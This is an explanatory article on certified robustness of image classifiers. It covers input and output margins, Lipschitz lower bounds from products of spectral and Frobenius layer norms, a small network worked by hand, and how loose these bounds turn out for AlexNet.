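# Robustness of deep networks as a lower bound on the margin, and the role of weight norms

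## Robustness as distance to the decision boundary

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. Most image classifiers today are deep neural networks, which take a photograph as a list of pixel colour values and pass it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix (the weights), adds a constant vector (the bias) and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry. The most common such function is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer returns one score per class, and the label is the class with the highest score.

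Each input is a list of numbers, or equivalently a point in a space with one dimension per number. The classifier divides this space into regions, each with its own label. The decision boundary is the surface where regions meet, and the two highest scores are tied there. A classifier is robust at an input if the boundary is far away, because then no small change to the input alters the label. This distance is hard to compute for a deep network, but the sizes of the weights give a guaranteed minimum. How close this minimum is to the true distance depends greatly on how the network was built and trained.

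In ordinary trained networks, the decision boundary often lies very close to the inputs. An adversarial example is a slightly changed input, found by deliberate search, that the classifier gets wrong. In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) show a photograph that a network labels "whale" and a barely altered copy that it labels "turtle". For GoogLeNet, a large image network of that time, the changes their search found averaged only about 0.2% of the photograph's Euclidean length. Random noise of that size rarely changes the label. Accuracy on ordinary test images therefore reveals little about the distance to the boundary, since a network can classify nearly all of them correctly even when the boundary is very close to each one.

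### Two things called a margin

The input margin is the distance from an input x to the nearest point that the classifier labels differently. If the classifier labels x correctly, this is the infimum of ‖x′ − x‖ over all misclassified x′. In *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Lyu and Li (2019) define robustness this way and assign zero robustness to misclassified inputs. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measure the distance to the nearest change of label even when x is misclassified, so the two definitions differ only on misclassified inputs.

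The output margin is the score of the predicted (or true) class minus the highest other score, and it can be computed from a single forward pass. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) points out that the literature uses "margin" for both this quantity and the distance to the decision boundary. A large value of one need not mean a large value of the other. Training usually targets the output margin, and *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks* (2016) warns that increasing it does not necessarily move the boundary away from the data.

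A linear classifier shows how the two are related. With two classes it needs only one score, f(x) = w·x + b, whose sign decides the label and whose absolute value is the output margin. To reach the boundary, a step r has to change f by |f(x)|. The step changes f by w·r, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality |w·r| is at most ‖w‖‖r‖. So no step shorter than |f(x)|/‖w‖ can reach the boundary, while the step −f(x)w/‖w‖², straight along w, reaches it with exactly that length. Hence:

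input margin = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖

For a linear classifier with w = (3, 4) and b = −5, the point x = (3, 4) has a score of 9 + 16 − 5 = 20. The norm of w is 5, so the input margin is 20/5 = 4. The shortest step to the decision boundary is (−2.4, −3.2), which leads to (0.6, 0.8), where the score is zero.

Doubling w and b doubles the output margin, raising the score to 40, but the norm also doubles, to 10. The distance is still 4 because 6x₁ + 8x₂ − 10 = 0 describes the same line as 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 = 0. The effect is stronger in deeper networks. Lyu and Li study networks, such as ReLU networks without bias terms, in which multiplying all the parameters by c multiplies the scores by cᴸ, where L is the number of layers. Doubling all the weights of such a network with four layers makes its output margins 16 times as large without changing any predicted label. An output margin therefore indicates robustness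 only after it is divided by some measure of the size of the weights.

With more than two classes, each rival class k has its own boundary, at distance (f_y − f_k)/‖w_y − w_k‖ from the input, where y is the predicted class. The input margin is the smallest of these distances. The class with the second-highest score does not always have the nearest boundary. For example, the boundary is at distance 2 for a rival 2 points behind whose weights differ from the winner's by a vector of length 1, but at distance 1 for a rival 3 points behind with a difference of length 3. If we measure a change to the input by the largest change to any single number (the ℓ∞ distance, common in work on images) instead of by Euclidean length, the divisor becomes the sum of the absolute values of the entries of w_y − w_k. A score difference of 20 and a sum of 7 then give a distance of 20/7, or about 2.9.

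### How far a function can stretch

In the linear case ‖w‖ is the greatest rate at which the score can change per unit of distance. The Lipschitz constant extends this idea to other functions. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a systematic review, call a function f K-Lipschitz if

‖f(u) − f(v)‖ ≤ K‖u − v‖ for all inputs u and v,

and the smallest such K is the Lipschitz constant: the largest factor by which f can stretch the distance between two inputs. For a differentiable function with one output, defined on the whole space, it equals the supremum of the length of the gradient. The gradient of w·x + b is w everywhere, which gives ‖w‖ again. The ReLU has constant 1, since it never moves two numbers further apart. The gradient of a deep network varies from place to place, and one constant has to cover the steepest place of all, even if that place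 is far from any real photograph. This is one reason why guarantees that rest on a single constant tend to be cautious.

For a linear layer Wx + b, the Lipschitz constant in Euclidean distance is the spectral norm of W, its largest singular value, which is the most that W can stretch any vector. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, is easier to compute. It is never smaller than the spectral norm, because its square equals the sum of the squares of all the singular values. The gap is small for the diagonal matrix with diagonal entries 3 and 4, which has spectral norm 4 and Frobenius norm 5, but large for the identity matrix with 1,000 rows, which has spectral norm 1 and Frobenius norm about 31.6. Dividing by the Frobenius norm instead of the spectral norm therefore still gives a valid lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary, but for a wide layer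 that bound can be much smaller than necessary.

### Why the useful bound is a lower one

An attack that finds an adversarial example at distance d proves that the input margin is at most d. *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* (2022) makes explicit that a failed attack proves nothing, because a better search might have succeeded. This problem has arisen in practice, when researchers broke seven of the defences accepted at ICLR 2018 soon after their acceptance.

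Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, measured how much farther a strong attack moves an image than it needs to. They trained a network with fewer than 100 hidden neurons on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, and took ten test images with nine wrong target labels for each. After the attack had found an adversarial example, an exact solver searched for a closer one by repeatedly halving the range of possible distances. In ℓ∞ distance, the solver finished on 38 of the 90 cases. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, the attack's average distance on those cases was 0.042, and the true minimum averaged 0.038. The attack's distance was about 12% too large on average. In many cases, however, the closest adversarial example needed 30% or 40% less change than the attack's best, because gradient descent had settled in a local minimum.

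The exact solver in that experiment was Reluplex, which Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Reluplex* to decide whether any input in a given region leads to outputs of a given kind. For robustness, the region is a box around the image, and the outputs are those where another class scores at least as high as the right one. Exact solving isn't always practical because there can be too many combinations of ReLU states. Each ReLU either passes its input on or blocks it. Once every ReLU's state is fixed, the network is linear and the question is easy, but 300 ReLUs have 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) combinations. Reluplex avoids checking most of them, and it proved useful properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs.

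In the worst case there is probably no such escape. Katz and colleagues argued that the question is NP-complete: a fast method for every instance would also give a fast method for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Their proof turns a logical formula into a network. The formula is a list of clauses, each of which demands that at least one of three true-or-false statements holds. Write q₁, q₂ and q₃ for those statements, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and a single ReLU can evaluate the clause:

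1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

This is 1 if any of the three is true and 0 otherwise. The sum over all n clauses reaches n only if some assignment satisfies the whole formula, so finding an input with that output is as hard as solving the formula. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found gaps in the original argument, including that it set no limit on how many digits the input might need. They repaired the proof and showed that the problem is hard even with one hidden layer and one output.

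Deciding whether a region contains a bad input is NP-complete. Deciding whether every input in the region is safe is coNP-complete, as *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) states. An exact value for the input margin would answer both questions. Approximating the margin is also hard. In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a result within a factor of 0.99 ln n of the smallest adversarial change, where n is the number of neurons and the size of a change is the sum of the absolute changes to the input coordinates. These results concern the worst case, and exact or nearly exact verification of particular networks is still an active field. Eight teams entered the 2025 round of its annual contest, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International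 Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

What remains for large networks is a bound from below. A certified radius is a computed number that comes with a proof that it is no larger than the input margin. Weng and colleagues put all three kinds of number side by side for a digit network with two layers of 20 neurons, averaging over 100 images in ℓ∞ distance:

| Kind of number | Distance |
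|---|---|
| Certified radius, from a fast method that encloses each ReLU between two straight lines | 0.031 |
| Exact minimum, from Reluplex | 0.078 |
| Smallest change that an attack found | 0.081 |

The attack's estimate was much closer to the true distance to the decision boundary than the certified radius, which was two and a half times too small. But the certified radius, unlike the attack's estimate, guarantees that no smaller change to the input will alter the classification, including changes that nobody has tried. The method that computes it also ran more than 10,000 times faster than the exact solver.

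Dividing the output margin by √2·L, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the scores, gives a simpler certified radius for Euclidean distance. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that computing L exactly is NP-hard even for two-layer ReLU networks. The guarantee still holds if L is replaced by an upper bound, which only makes the radius smaller, but not if L is underestimated.

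### What a certified radius promises

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) compares two networks on one image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The first is a ResNet-56, an ordinary image network trained without any limit on its Lipschitz constant. Its output margin at the image is 10.2, but a change of Euclidean length about 0.07 is enough to reduce the margin to zero. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the change is spread evenly over the image, each value moves by about a third of the smallest brightness step in an ordinary image file. The second is a 1-Lipschitz network, built so that its outputs never move further than its inputs. Its certified radius at the same image is about 0.24, so by the formula above its output margin must be about 0.34, a thirtieth of the ResNet's.

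The ResNet's decision boundary has been found at a distance of 0.07 from this image, so its input margin is at most 0.07, while the other network's is guaranteed to be at least 0.24. Better measurement could widen the gap between the two networks but could not close it. This comparison covers only one image, so it doesn't show how the networks compare on average.

Brau and colleagues stress that being robust is different from having a certificate of robustness. A network may be hard to fool even if there is no way to prove it, while a linear classifier's distance to the boundary can always be computed exactly, even when it is tiny. A certificate also doesn't show that the label is right. It guarantees that the label stays the same throughout a neighbourhood of the input, so a network that is wrong at the input is wrong throughout that neighbourhood. For example, a classifier that labels every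 image "turtle" has an unlimited radius at every input.

The usual measure of success, certified robust accuracy, is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that have a certified radius of at least a stated size. If the network labels 90 of 100 test images correctly and 60 of those 90 have a certified radius of at least 0.25, the certified robust accuracy at 0.25 is 60%. The true share of images that are both correctly classified and robust at that distance is between 60% and 90%, because some of the other 30 correctly classified images may also be robust at that distance even though the certificate was too weak to prove it.

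## Deriving the lower bound from the weights: a small network worked by hand

For a linear classifier, the absolute score divided by ‖w‖ is the exact distance to the decision boundary. For a deep network, dividing the absolute score by the product of the layers' weight matrix norms gives a certified radius, which is a lower bound on the input margin. For a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons, we can compute both this radius and the exact margin by hand and see why they differ.

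### The proof for two classes

The network has a single output f(x), whose sign decides the label, and L layers with weight matrices W₁ to W_L. A ReLU follows every layer except the last. We send two inputs, u and v, through the network and track the distance between them.

A linear layer turns the inputs into Wu + b and Wv + b. The bias cancels in the difference, which is W(u − v), and the length of this vector is at most ‖W‖₂‖u − v‖, where ‖W‖₂ is the spectral norm. The ReLU, with its Lipschitz constant of 1, cannot increase the distance either. When one function follows another, their factors multiply: if the first layer at most doubles the distance and the second at most triples it, the two together increase it at most sixfold. For the whole network,

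|f(u) − f(v)| ≤ ‖W_L‖₂ ⋯ ‖W₂‖₂ ‖W₁‖₂ ‖u − v‖

The product of the norms is the product bound, an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of f. To get from here to robustness, let u be the input x and let v be any point x′ with a different label. The score at x′ is zero or has the opposite sign, so the two scores differ by at least |f(x)|. The distance from x to x′ is therefore at least |f(x)| divided by the product. This holds for every such x′, and so:

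input margin ≥ |f(x)| / (‖W₁‖₂ ‖W₂‖₂ ⋯ ‖W_L‖₂)

The argument does not depend on the data or the training method. The norms are computed once per network, and each certified radius then takes one forward pass and one division. But the radius may be very small. Brau and colleagues call the product of the norms "overly pessimistic" for typical networks that were not trained to control it.

### The hand-worked network

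Let

f(x) = w₂ · ReLU(W₁x), with W₁ = diag(2, 1) and w₂ = (1, −2)

where diag(2, 1) is the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1. At x = (3, 1) the first layer produces (6, 1), the ReLU leaves both numbers alone, and the output is 6 − 2 = 4.

The exact input margin is √2, or about 1.414. Where both inputs are positive, f(x) = 2x₁ − 2x₂, so the decision boundary there is the line x₁ = x₂. The nearest point on it is (2, 2), which is √2 away. Outside that quadrant, the score is zero or negative only where x₁ ≤ 0, and all those points are at least 3 away.

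The lower bound uses the spectral norm of W₁, which is 2, and the length of w₂, which is √5. The certified radius is 4/(2√5), or about 0.894, which is 63% of the true distance.

The step to the nearest boundary point is (−1, 1), with length 1.414. The first layer turns it into (−2, 1), with length 2.236, a stretch of 1.58 where the bound allows for 2. The second layer turns (−2, 1) into a score change of −4, which is 1.79 per unit of length where the bound allows for 2.24. The bound therefore overestimates the two layers' effects by factors of 1.26 and 1.25. These multiply to 1.58, which is the ratio of the true distance, 1.414, to the lower bound, 0.894. The overestimates arise because W₁ stretches most along the first coordinate, while w₂ responds most strongly to changes along (1, −2), which lies mostly along the second. The product of the norms equals the true Lipschitz constant only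 if some step is the worst case for both layers at once, and no such step exists here.

When the directions line up, the bound can be exact. If we replace w₂ by (1, 0) and add a bias of −4 to the output, the score at x becomes 6 − 4 = 2 and the boundary becomes the line x₁ = 2, at distance 1 from x. The bound is 2/(2 · 1) = 1, which equals this distance.

In a deeper network, the bound can loosen at every junction between two layers. Luo and colleagues describe SeqLip, a method by Virmaux and Scaman (2018) that corrects the product of the layer norms for the angle between the output direction a layer amplifies most and the direction to which the next layer is most sensitive. Their formula raises the certified radius of the hand-worked network from 0.894 to about 1.155. Virmaux and Scaman also considered very wide layers in which these directions are random and independent. If one singular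 value dominates each matrix, the product is too large by a factor of about π at every junction, or π⁹ (nearly 30,000) for ten layers. The directions in real networks are not independent across layers, so this figure is an illustration, not an estimate for any trained network.

### Spectral norm or Frobenius norm

Using Frobenius norms in the divisor also gives a valid bound. The Frobenius norm of W₁ is √(2² + 1²) = √5. A single-row matrix has equal Frobenius and spectral norms, so the factor for w₂ stays at √5, and the certified radius becomes 4/5 = 0.8. This is only slightly smaller than the radius from spectral norms, and Frobenius norms take less computation.

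Suppose we insert ten more layers after the first ReLU, each consisting of the 2×2 identity matrix followed by a ReLU. The inputs to these layers are never negative, so the layers pass them on unchanged, and the network keeps the same function and decision boundary. Each identity matrix has spectral norm 1 but Frobenius norm √2, so the ten layers leave the product of spectral norms unchanged and multiply the product of Frobenius norms by (√2)^10 = 32.

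| Distance at x = (3, 1) | Original network | With ten identity layers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact input margin | 1.414 | 1.414 |
| Bound from spectral norms | 0.894 | 0.894 |
| Bound from Frobenius norms | 0.8 | 0.025 |

*Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks* contains the general version of this comparison. For L square matrices, each with M perpendicular rows of length 1, the product of the spectral norms is 1 and the product of the Frobenius norms is M^(L/2). The Frobenius bound therefore needs an output margin M^(L/2) times as large to guarantee the same radius, and this factor grows exponentially with depth. For three such layers of width 784, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, the factor is 28³ = 21,952.

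The spectral and Frobenius norms differ because the Frobenius norm does not depend on the angles between the rows. If M rows of length 1 all point the same way, a unit input in that direction produces an output of 1 from every row, and both norms equal √M. If the rows are perpendicular, the Frobenius norm is still √M, but the spectral norm is 1 because the matrix does not lengthen any input.

The same work places the two products at the end of a chain of four lower bounds on the input margin. The first two use the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of the scores with respect to the inputs. Its spectral norm at a point is the largest factor by which the network stretches very small steps from there. From largest to smallest bound, the divisors are:

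1. the largest Jacobian norm within a ball around x whose radius is the input margin
2. the largest Jacobian norm anywhere in the input region
3. the product of the layers' spectral norms
4. the product of the layers' Frobenius norms

The first divisor gives the best bound but cannot be computed directly, because it depends on the radius we are trying to find. Instead, one can choose a radius R in advance and find the largest Jacobian norm K within that distance of x. The smaller of R and |f(x)|/K is then a certified radius. In the hand-worked network, the gradient at x is (2, −2), with length 2.83, and the network is no steeper anywhere else, so both Jacobian bounds equal 4/2.83, or 1.414, which is exact. The bound becomes loose only when the product of norms replaces the Jacobian norm.

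The paper was mainly about generalization error, the difference between the error rates on training data and on new data, which a large input margin at the training points helps to limit. Its experiments in 2016 compared digit classifiers with two to five layers, trained on 5,000 MNIST images with every row of weights held at length 1. Under this constraint, every added layer or neuron increases the product of the Frobenius norms. The Frobenius bound therefore implied that deeper and wider networks would generalize worse, but they generalized better. The individual spectral norms were much smaller, but all of them were above 1, so their product also grew with depth. Of the three measures, only the largest Jacobian norm at the training images fell as the networks became deeper and wider, and at the test images it too rose with depth. Most later designs for certified robustness keep the spectral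 product from growing with depth by holding the spectral norm of every layer at or below 1.

Computing the Frobenius norm takes a single pass over the weights. The spectral norm is usually estimated by power iteration, which starts with a random vector, multiplies it by W and then by the transpose of W, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. The vector turns towards the direction that W stretches most. For diag(2, 1) and a starting vector with equal entries, the first three estimates of the norm are 1.58, 1.96 and 1.997. They approach the true value of 2 from below, so stopping early makes the divisor too small, and the computed radius may not be a lower bound. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) derives a correction that turns the estimate into an upper bound with a known probability. With 128 random starting vectors, the chance that this bound fails is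 below 10⁻¹².

### What rescaling changes

Doubling both W₁ and w₂ raises the output from 4 to 16 and the product of the norms from 2√5 to 8√5, so the ratio remains 0.894. In general, multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number c multiplies both the score and the product of the norms by c, provided the network has no biases or the biases scale to match. The same holds for Frobenius norms. Scaling up the weights therefore cannot increase the certified radius, although training can increase such a ratio by changing the directions of the weights.

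Rescaling individual neurons, by contrast, can change the bound. If we double the second row of W₁ and halve the second entry of w₂, the second hidden neuron's output doubles and its output weight halves, so f is unchanged. The weights are now diag(2, 2) and (1, −1), the product of the norms is 2√2, and the certified radius is 1.414, the exact distance. Scaling the other way, to diag(2, 0.1) and (1, −20), also leaves f unchanged but reduces the certified radius to about 0.1. The bound thus depends on how the weights are divided between neighbouring layers, which has no effect on the network's actual robustness.

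### More than two classes

A classifier with several classes has a vector of scores F(x), and the label changes when some rival j catches up with the predicted class y. Suppose that F has Lipschitz constant L. Moving the input by δ then moves the score vector by at most L‖δ‖. The most efficient way to close the gap between two scores is to lower one and raise the other by the same amount a. This moves the score vector by √(a² + a²) = √2·a, so a is at most L‖δ‖/√2, and the gap shrinks by at most 2a = √2·L‖δ‖. It follows that

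input margin ≥ output margin / (√2·L)

This is Proposition 1 of Tsuzuku and colleagues. The product of the spectral norms can replace L. If the network ends in a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities without changing their order, the calculation uses the scores from before the softmax.

The factor √2 is the best possible without further information about the network. Take a classifier that uses its two inputs as its two scores, F(x) = x. Its Lipschitz constant is 1, and at (3, 1) its output margin is 2. The formula gives 2/√2 = √2, which is exactly the distance to the line where the scores tie. *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks* multiplies by √2 in its printed definition of the score, but its proof requires division by √2. The printed formula would give 2√2 for this classifier, twice the true distance.

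A second version makes use of the last layer. Let w_j be the row of its weight matrix that produces the score of class j, and let K be the Lipschitz constant of everything before it. Apart from a constant, the gap between y and j is w_y − w_j multiplied by the output of the earlier layers. A step δ moves that output by at most K‖δ‖, so the gap changes by at most K‖w_y − w_j‖‖δ‖. Dividing each gap by its own rate and taking the smallest result gives Proposition 2 of Tsuzuku and colleagues:

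input margin ≥ the smallest value of (F_y − F_j) / (K‖w_y − w_j‖) over all rivals j

If the Lipschitz constants come from multiplying layer norms, this version is never worse than the first, because ‖w_y − w_j‖ is at most √2 times the spectral norm of the last layer. It is much better when two classes have similar weight vectors, because their scores then change together and the gap between them changes little.

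To compare both versions of the bound on the hand-worked network, we replace w₂ with a last layer whose rows are (1, 0) and (0, 2), so that the network outputs two scores instead of one. At x = (3, 1) the scores are 6 and 2. The gap is still 4, and the difference between the rows is still (1, −2), so the decision boundary near x has not moved. The last layer has spectral norm 2, so the first version gives 4/(√2 · 2 · 2), or about 0.707. The second gives 4/(2√5), or about 0.894, as before.

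The exact Lipschitz constant of this two-score network is only 2, because the two layers together multiply each positive input by 2. With that constant, the first version gives 4/(2√2) = 1.414, which is the exact distance. A tighter Lipschitz constant can therefore matter more than the choice between the two formulas.

### Other ways to measure a change

The same argument works for other distances if each layer's factor refers to the chosen distance. In ℓ∞ distance, the factor for a single neuron is the sum of its absolute weights, as for a linear classifier, so the factor for a layer is the largest such sum in any row. In ℓ1 distance, where the size of a step is the sum of the absolute changes, it is the largest sum in any column. The ReLU still has a factor of 1. For the hand-worked network with its single output, the results are:

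| Distance | Factor for W₁ | Factor for w₂ | Certified radius | Exact input margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| ℓ2 (Euclidean) | 2 | 2.236 | 0.894 | 1.414 |
| ℓ∞ | 2 | 3 | 0.667 | 1 |

The factors for w₂ are examples of dual norms. By Hölder's inequality, which generalizes Cauchy–Schwarz, a linear score changes by at most the ℓp norm of the step times the ℓq norm of the weights, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The factor is therefore the sum of the weights' absolute values for ℓ∞ steps and the largest absolute value for ℓ1 steps.

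With several classes, the factor √2 also changes. Luo and colleagues prove that the divisor is generally 2^(1−1/p) times the Lipschitz constant for ℓp distance. For ℓ∞ the factor is 2, because the winning score can fall by the full amount while a rival's rises by the same amount. For ℓ1 it is 1, because the two changes together cannot exceed that amount.

If each of d inputs changes by at most t, the Euclidean length of the change is at most √d·t, so a Euclidean radius r guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of r/√d. In the two-dimensional example, this gives 0.894/√2 ≈ 0.632, slightly less than the 0.667 from the direct calculation.

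For images, the conversion makes the radius much smaller. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so the divisor is 28. Tsuzuku and colleagues reached a median Euclidean radius of 1.02 after special training, which guarantees only 0.036 per pixel. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the divisor is 388. A Euclidean radius of 0.5 guarantees about 0.0013 per value, a third of the smallest brightness step in an ordinary image file. The Euclidean guarantee still covers much larger changes to a few pixels, which the converted number doesn't show.

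### Convolutions

Most image networks contain convolutional layers, which apply a small grid of weights, the kernel, at every position in the image. This operation is linear, so it is equivalent to multiplication by a large matrix in which the same few weights appear in every row. The layer's factor in the bound is the spectral norm of that matrix.

Arranging the kernel's own weights in a small matrix, with one row per output channel, and using its norm instead of the full convolution's can make the computed radius too large. Earlier work on limiting spectral norms did this, as *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* (2018) points out. Tsuzuku and colleagues proved that, for images at least as large as the kernel, the small matrix never has the larger norm, and that its norm can be too small by a factor of up to √n, where n is the largest number of kernel positions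 that use the same input value. For a 3×3 kernel that moves one pixel at a time, n is 9 and the factor is 3.

A 3×3 blur kernel with one channel and all weights equal to 1/9 replaces each pixel with the average of its neighbourhood. If the image wraps round at the edges, a uniform grey image passes through unchanged, and the true norm is 1. The nine weights arranged in a row have norm 1/3. Using 1/3 instead of the true norm makes the radius three times too large, and with ten such layers the factor is 3¹⁰, or 59,049. *Generalization bounds for deep convolutional neural networks* (2019) works out the case of c input and c output channels and a k×k kernel whose weights all equal ε. The true norm is εck², while the weights arranged in a small matrix have norm εck, which is again too small by the full factor k.

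There are several correct ways to get the factor:

- For a kernel of height h and width w, *Asymptotic Singular Value Distribution of Linear Convolutional Layers* (2020) proves that √(hw) times the norm of a suitably reshaped kernel is always large enough, whether or not the image wraps round at the edges. For the blur this gives √9 · 1/3 = 1, the exact value.
- Power iteration needs only the convolution and its transpose, both of which standard software provides, and never builds the enormous matrix. *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* shows that this also accounts for the padding at the edges and the distance between kernel positions.
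- If the image wraps round, a Fourier transform splits the convolution into one small matrix per frequency, and the largest of their spectral norms is the exact norm of the layer.

*The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* (2018) used the Fourier method to limit norms during training on CIFAR-10. Ten thousand training batches took 11,004 seconds with this method and 14,490 seconds with the shortcut of limiting the norm of the reshaped kernel.

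### Normalization, skip connections and attention

Batch normalization rescales each channel using averages from the training data. After training, these averages are fixed and the operation is linear. It multiplies channel i by γᵢ/√(σᵢ² + ε), where γᵢ is a learned scale, σᵢ² is the channel's variance, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Its Lipschitz constant is the largest absolute value among these factors. A channel with γᵢ = 1 and a standard deviation of 0.01 contributes a factor of nearly 100 if ε is negligible. As Tsuzuku and colleagues observed, batch normalization can therefore undo the effect of methods that limit only the weight matrices.

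Combining batch normalization with the linear layer before it often gives a smaller factor than multiplying their separate norms. If W₁ = diag(2, 1) and the normalization multiplies the two channels by 0.5 and 2, each operation has norm 2, so the product of the norms is 4. The combined operation is diag(1, 2), which has norm 2.

Residual networks contain skip connections, which add the input of a block to its output, so the block computes x + φ(x). By the triangle inequality, its Lipschitz constant is at most 1 plus that of φ. If φ has constant 1, the block may double distances, and ten such blocks in a row have a bound of 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The true value can be far lower. For example, if φ(x) = −x, the block always outputs zero, but the bound is still 2. Multiplying φ by a small number lowers the bound. Luo and colleagues describe LipsFormer, a network that multiplies each φ by learned weights,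 which start between 0.1 and 0.2. With weights of 0.1, the bound for ten blocks is 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. For networks with more complicated connections, they prove that multiplying the constants along each path from input to output and adding the products gives a valid bound.

The rules for the common building blocks, in Euclidean distance, are:

| Operation | Upper bound on the Lipschitz constant |
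|---|---|
| One function after another | L₁ · L₂ |
| Sum of two functions | L₁ + L₂ |
| Two outputs side by side | √(L₁² + L₂²) |
| Residual block x + φ(x) | 1 + the constant of φ |
| Average or max pooling | 1 without overlap; √n if up to n windows share a value |
| ReLU, tanh | 1 |
| Sigmoid | 1/4 |
| GELU, a smooth alternative to the ReLU | about 1.13 |

Standard self-attention, the central operation of transformers, has no entry because it has no finite constant. It computes scores by multiplying parts of the input together, so its sensitivity grows with the size of the input, just as the slope of x² grows with x. Layer normalization, also standard in transformers, divides by the standard deviation of its input and becomes arbitrarily steep as that deviation approaches zero. For an ordinary transformer, the product of the layers' constants is therefore infinite and the certified radius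 is zero. A useful bound requires either limiting the range of inputs or replacing these operations.

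## AlexNet: multiplying the layer norms of a network trained without constraints

In the hand-worked network, the certified radius was 63% of the true distance. AlexNet, the image classifier that Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton published in 2012, is an example of realistic size. It has five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones, and it sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. Its training did not keep the layers' spectral norms near 1.

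Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, the paper that introduced the term "adversarial example", bounded AlexNet's Lipschitz constant one layer at a time. For the convolutions they used a Fourier transform, adjusted for the distance between kernel positions. The last column multiplies their bounds together:

| Layer | Upper bound on its Lipschitz constant | Product so far |
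|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| Convolution 2 | 10 | 27.5 |
| Convolution 3 | 7 | 192.5 |
| Convolution 4 | 7.5 | 1,444 |
| Convolution 5 | 11 | 15,881 |
| Fully connected 1 | 3.12 | 49,550 |
| Fully connected 2 | 4 | 198,198 |
| Fully connected 3 | 4 | 792,792 |

No single layer has an extreme norm, but the product of the layer norms bounds the network's stretch only at 792,792. An output margin of 10 therefore gives a certified radius of 10/(√2 · 792,792), or about 0.0000089.

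With pixel values from 0 to 1, one brightness step in an ordinary image file is 1/255, or about 0.0039, which is 440 times this radius. Two different image files are at least one step apart, so the certificate covers no image file except the original. Covering a single step in a single colour value would require an output margin of about 4,400.

The adversarial examples that Szegedy and colleagues found for AlexNet changed colour values by 0.0065 on average (as a root mean square) over 64 photographs, which is less than two brightness steps. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, this is a Euclidean distance of about 2.5, roughly 280,000 times the certified radius. The true input margin lies between the certified radius and this distance.

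Even the product of 792,792 is too low to be a strict bound. Szegedy and colleagues counted max pooling as a factor of 1, but the pooling windows of the original AlexNet overlap. A single value can fall in up to four windows, so each of the three pooling layers can double the distance between two of its inputs. A strict bound would therefore be up to eight times as large, before any factor for the contrast normalization layers.

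### What a large bound proves

Szegedy and colleagues noted that a large upper bound does not prove that adversarial examples exist, because the network may never stretch the distance between two inputs by that much, though a small bound would guarantee that none exist within a certain distance. They suggested adding a penalty on each layer's bound to the training objective.

If a photograph has an output margin of 10, its scores must move by at least 10/√2, or 7.1, before the label can change. An adversarial example at distance 2.5 would prove that the Lipschitz constant is at least 2.8. From the layer table, we know only that the constant is at most about 800,000, or a few million with the pooling correction. The product bound could rule out adversarial examples at distance 2.5 only if the eight factors had a geometric mean of about 1.14 or less, but AlexNet's have a geometric mean of 5.5.

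### How far the product is from the truth

For very small networks, brute force can find the true constant. In *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, which introduced SeqLip, Scaman and Virmaux (2018) trained networks with two inputs and 20 neurons per layer. Because there are only two inputs, a search over a fine grid comes close to finding the point where the network is steepest.

| Layers | Product of Frobenius norms | Product of spectral norms | SeqLip | Steepest place on the grid |
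|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 648 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 4,283 | 134 | 72.9 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 22,341 | 295 | 130 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 7,343,800 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

The product of the spectral norms was about 5 times too large with four layers and over 1,100 times too large with ten. SeqLip's bound for ten layers was nearly eight times smaller, but still about 144 times too large. On a version of AlexNet with different weights from those in the 2013 table, the product was 36 million and SeqLip gave about 5.5 million. SeqLip's figure for AlexNet is not a guaranteed bound, because for layers of this size the method keeps only the 200 largest singular values and searches for the maximum step by step.

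Zou, Balan and Singh (2018), in *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that the norms of the five convolutional layers in another trained AlexNet multiply to 2,510. They then took 500 photographs and, at each one, computed the most these layers can stretch a very small change to the input, holding every ReLU and pooling choice fixed so that the network is linear. The largest result was 1.44, about 1,700 times smaller than the product. Other inputs could give a larger result, so 1.44 can't replace the product in a certificate, but it suggests that the product is a large overestimate.

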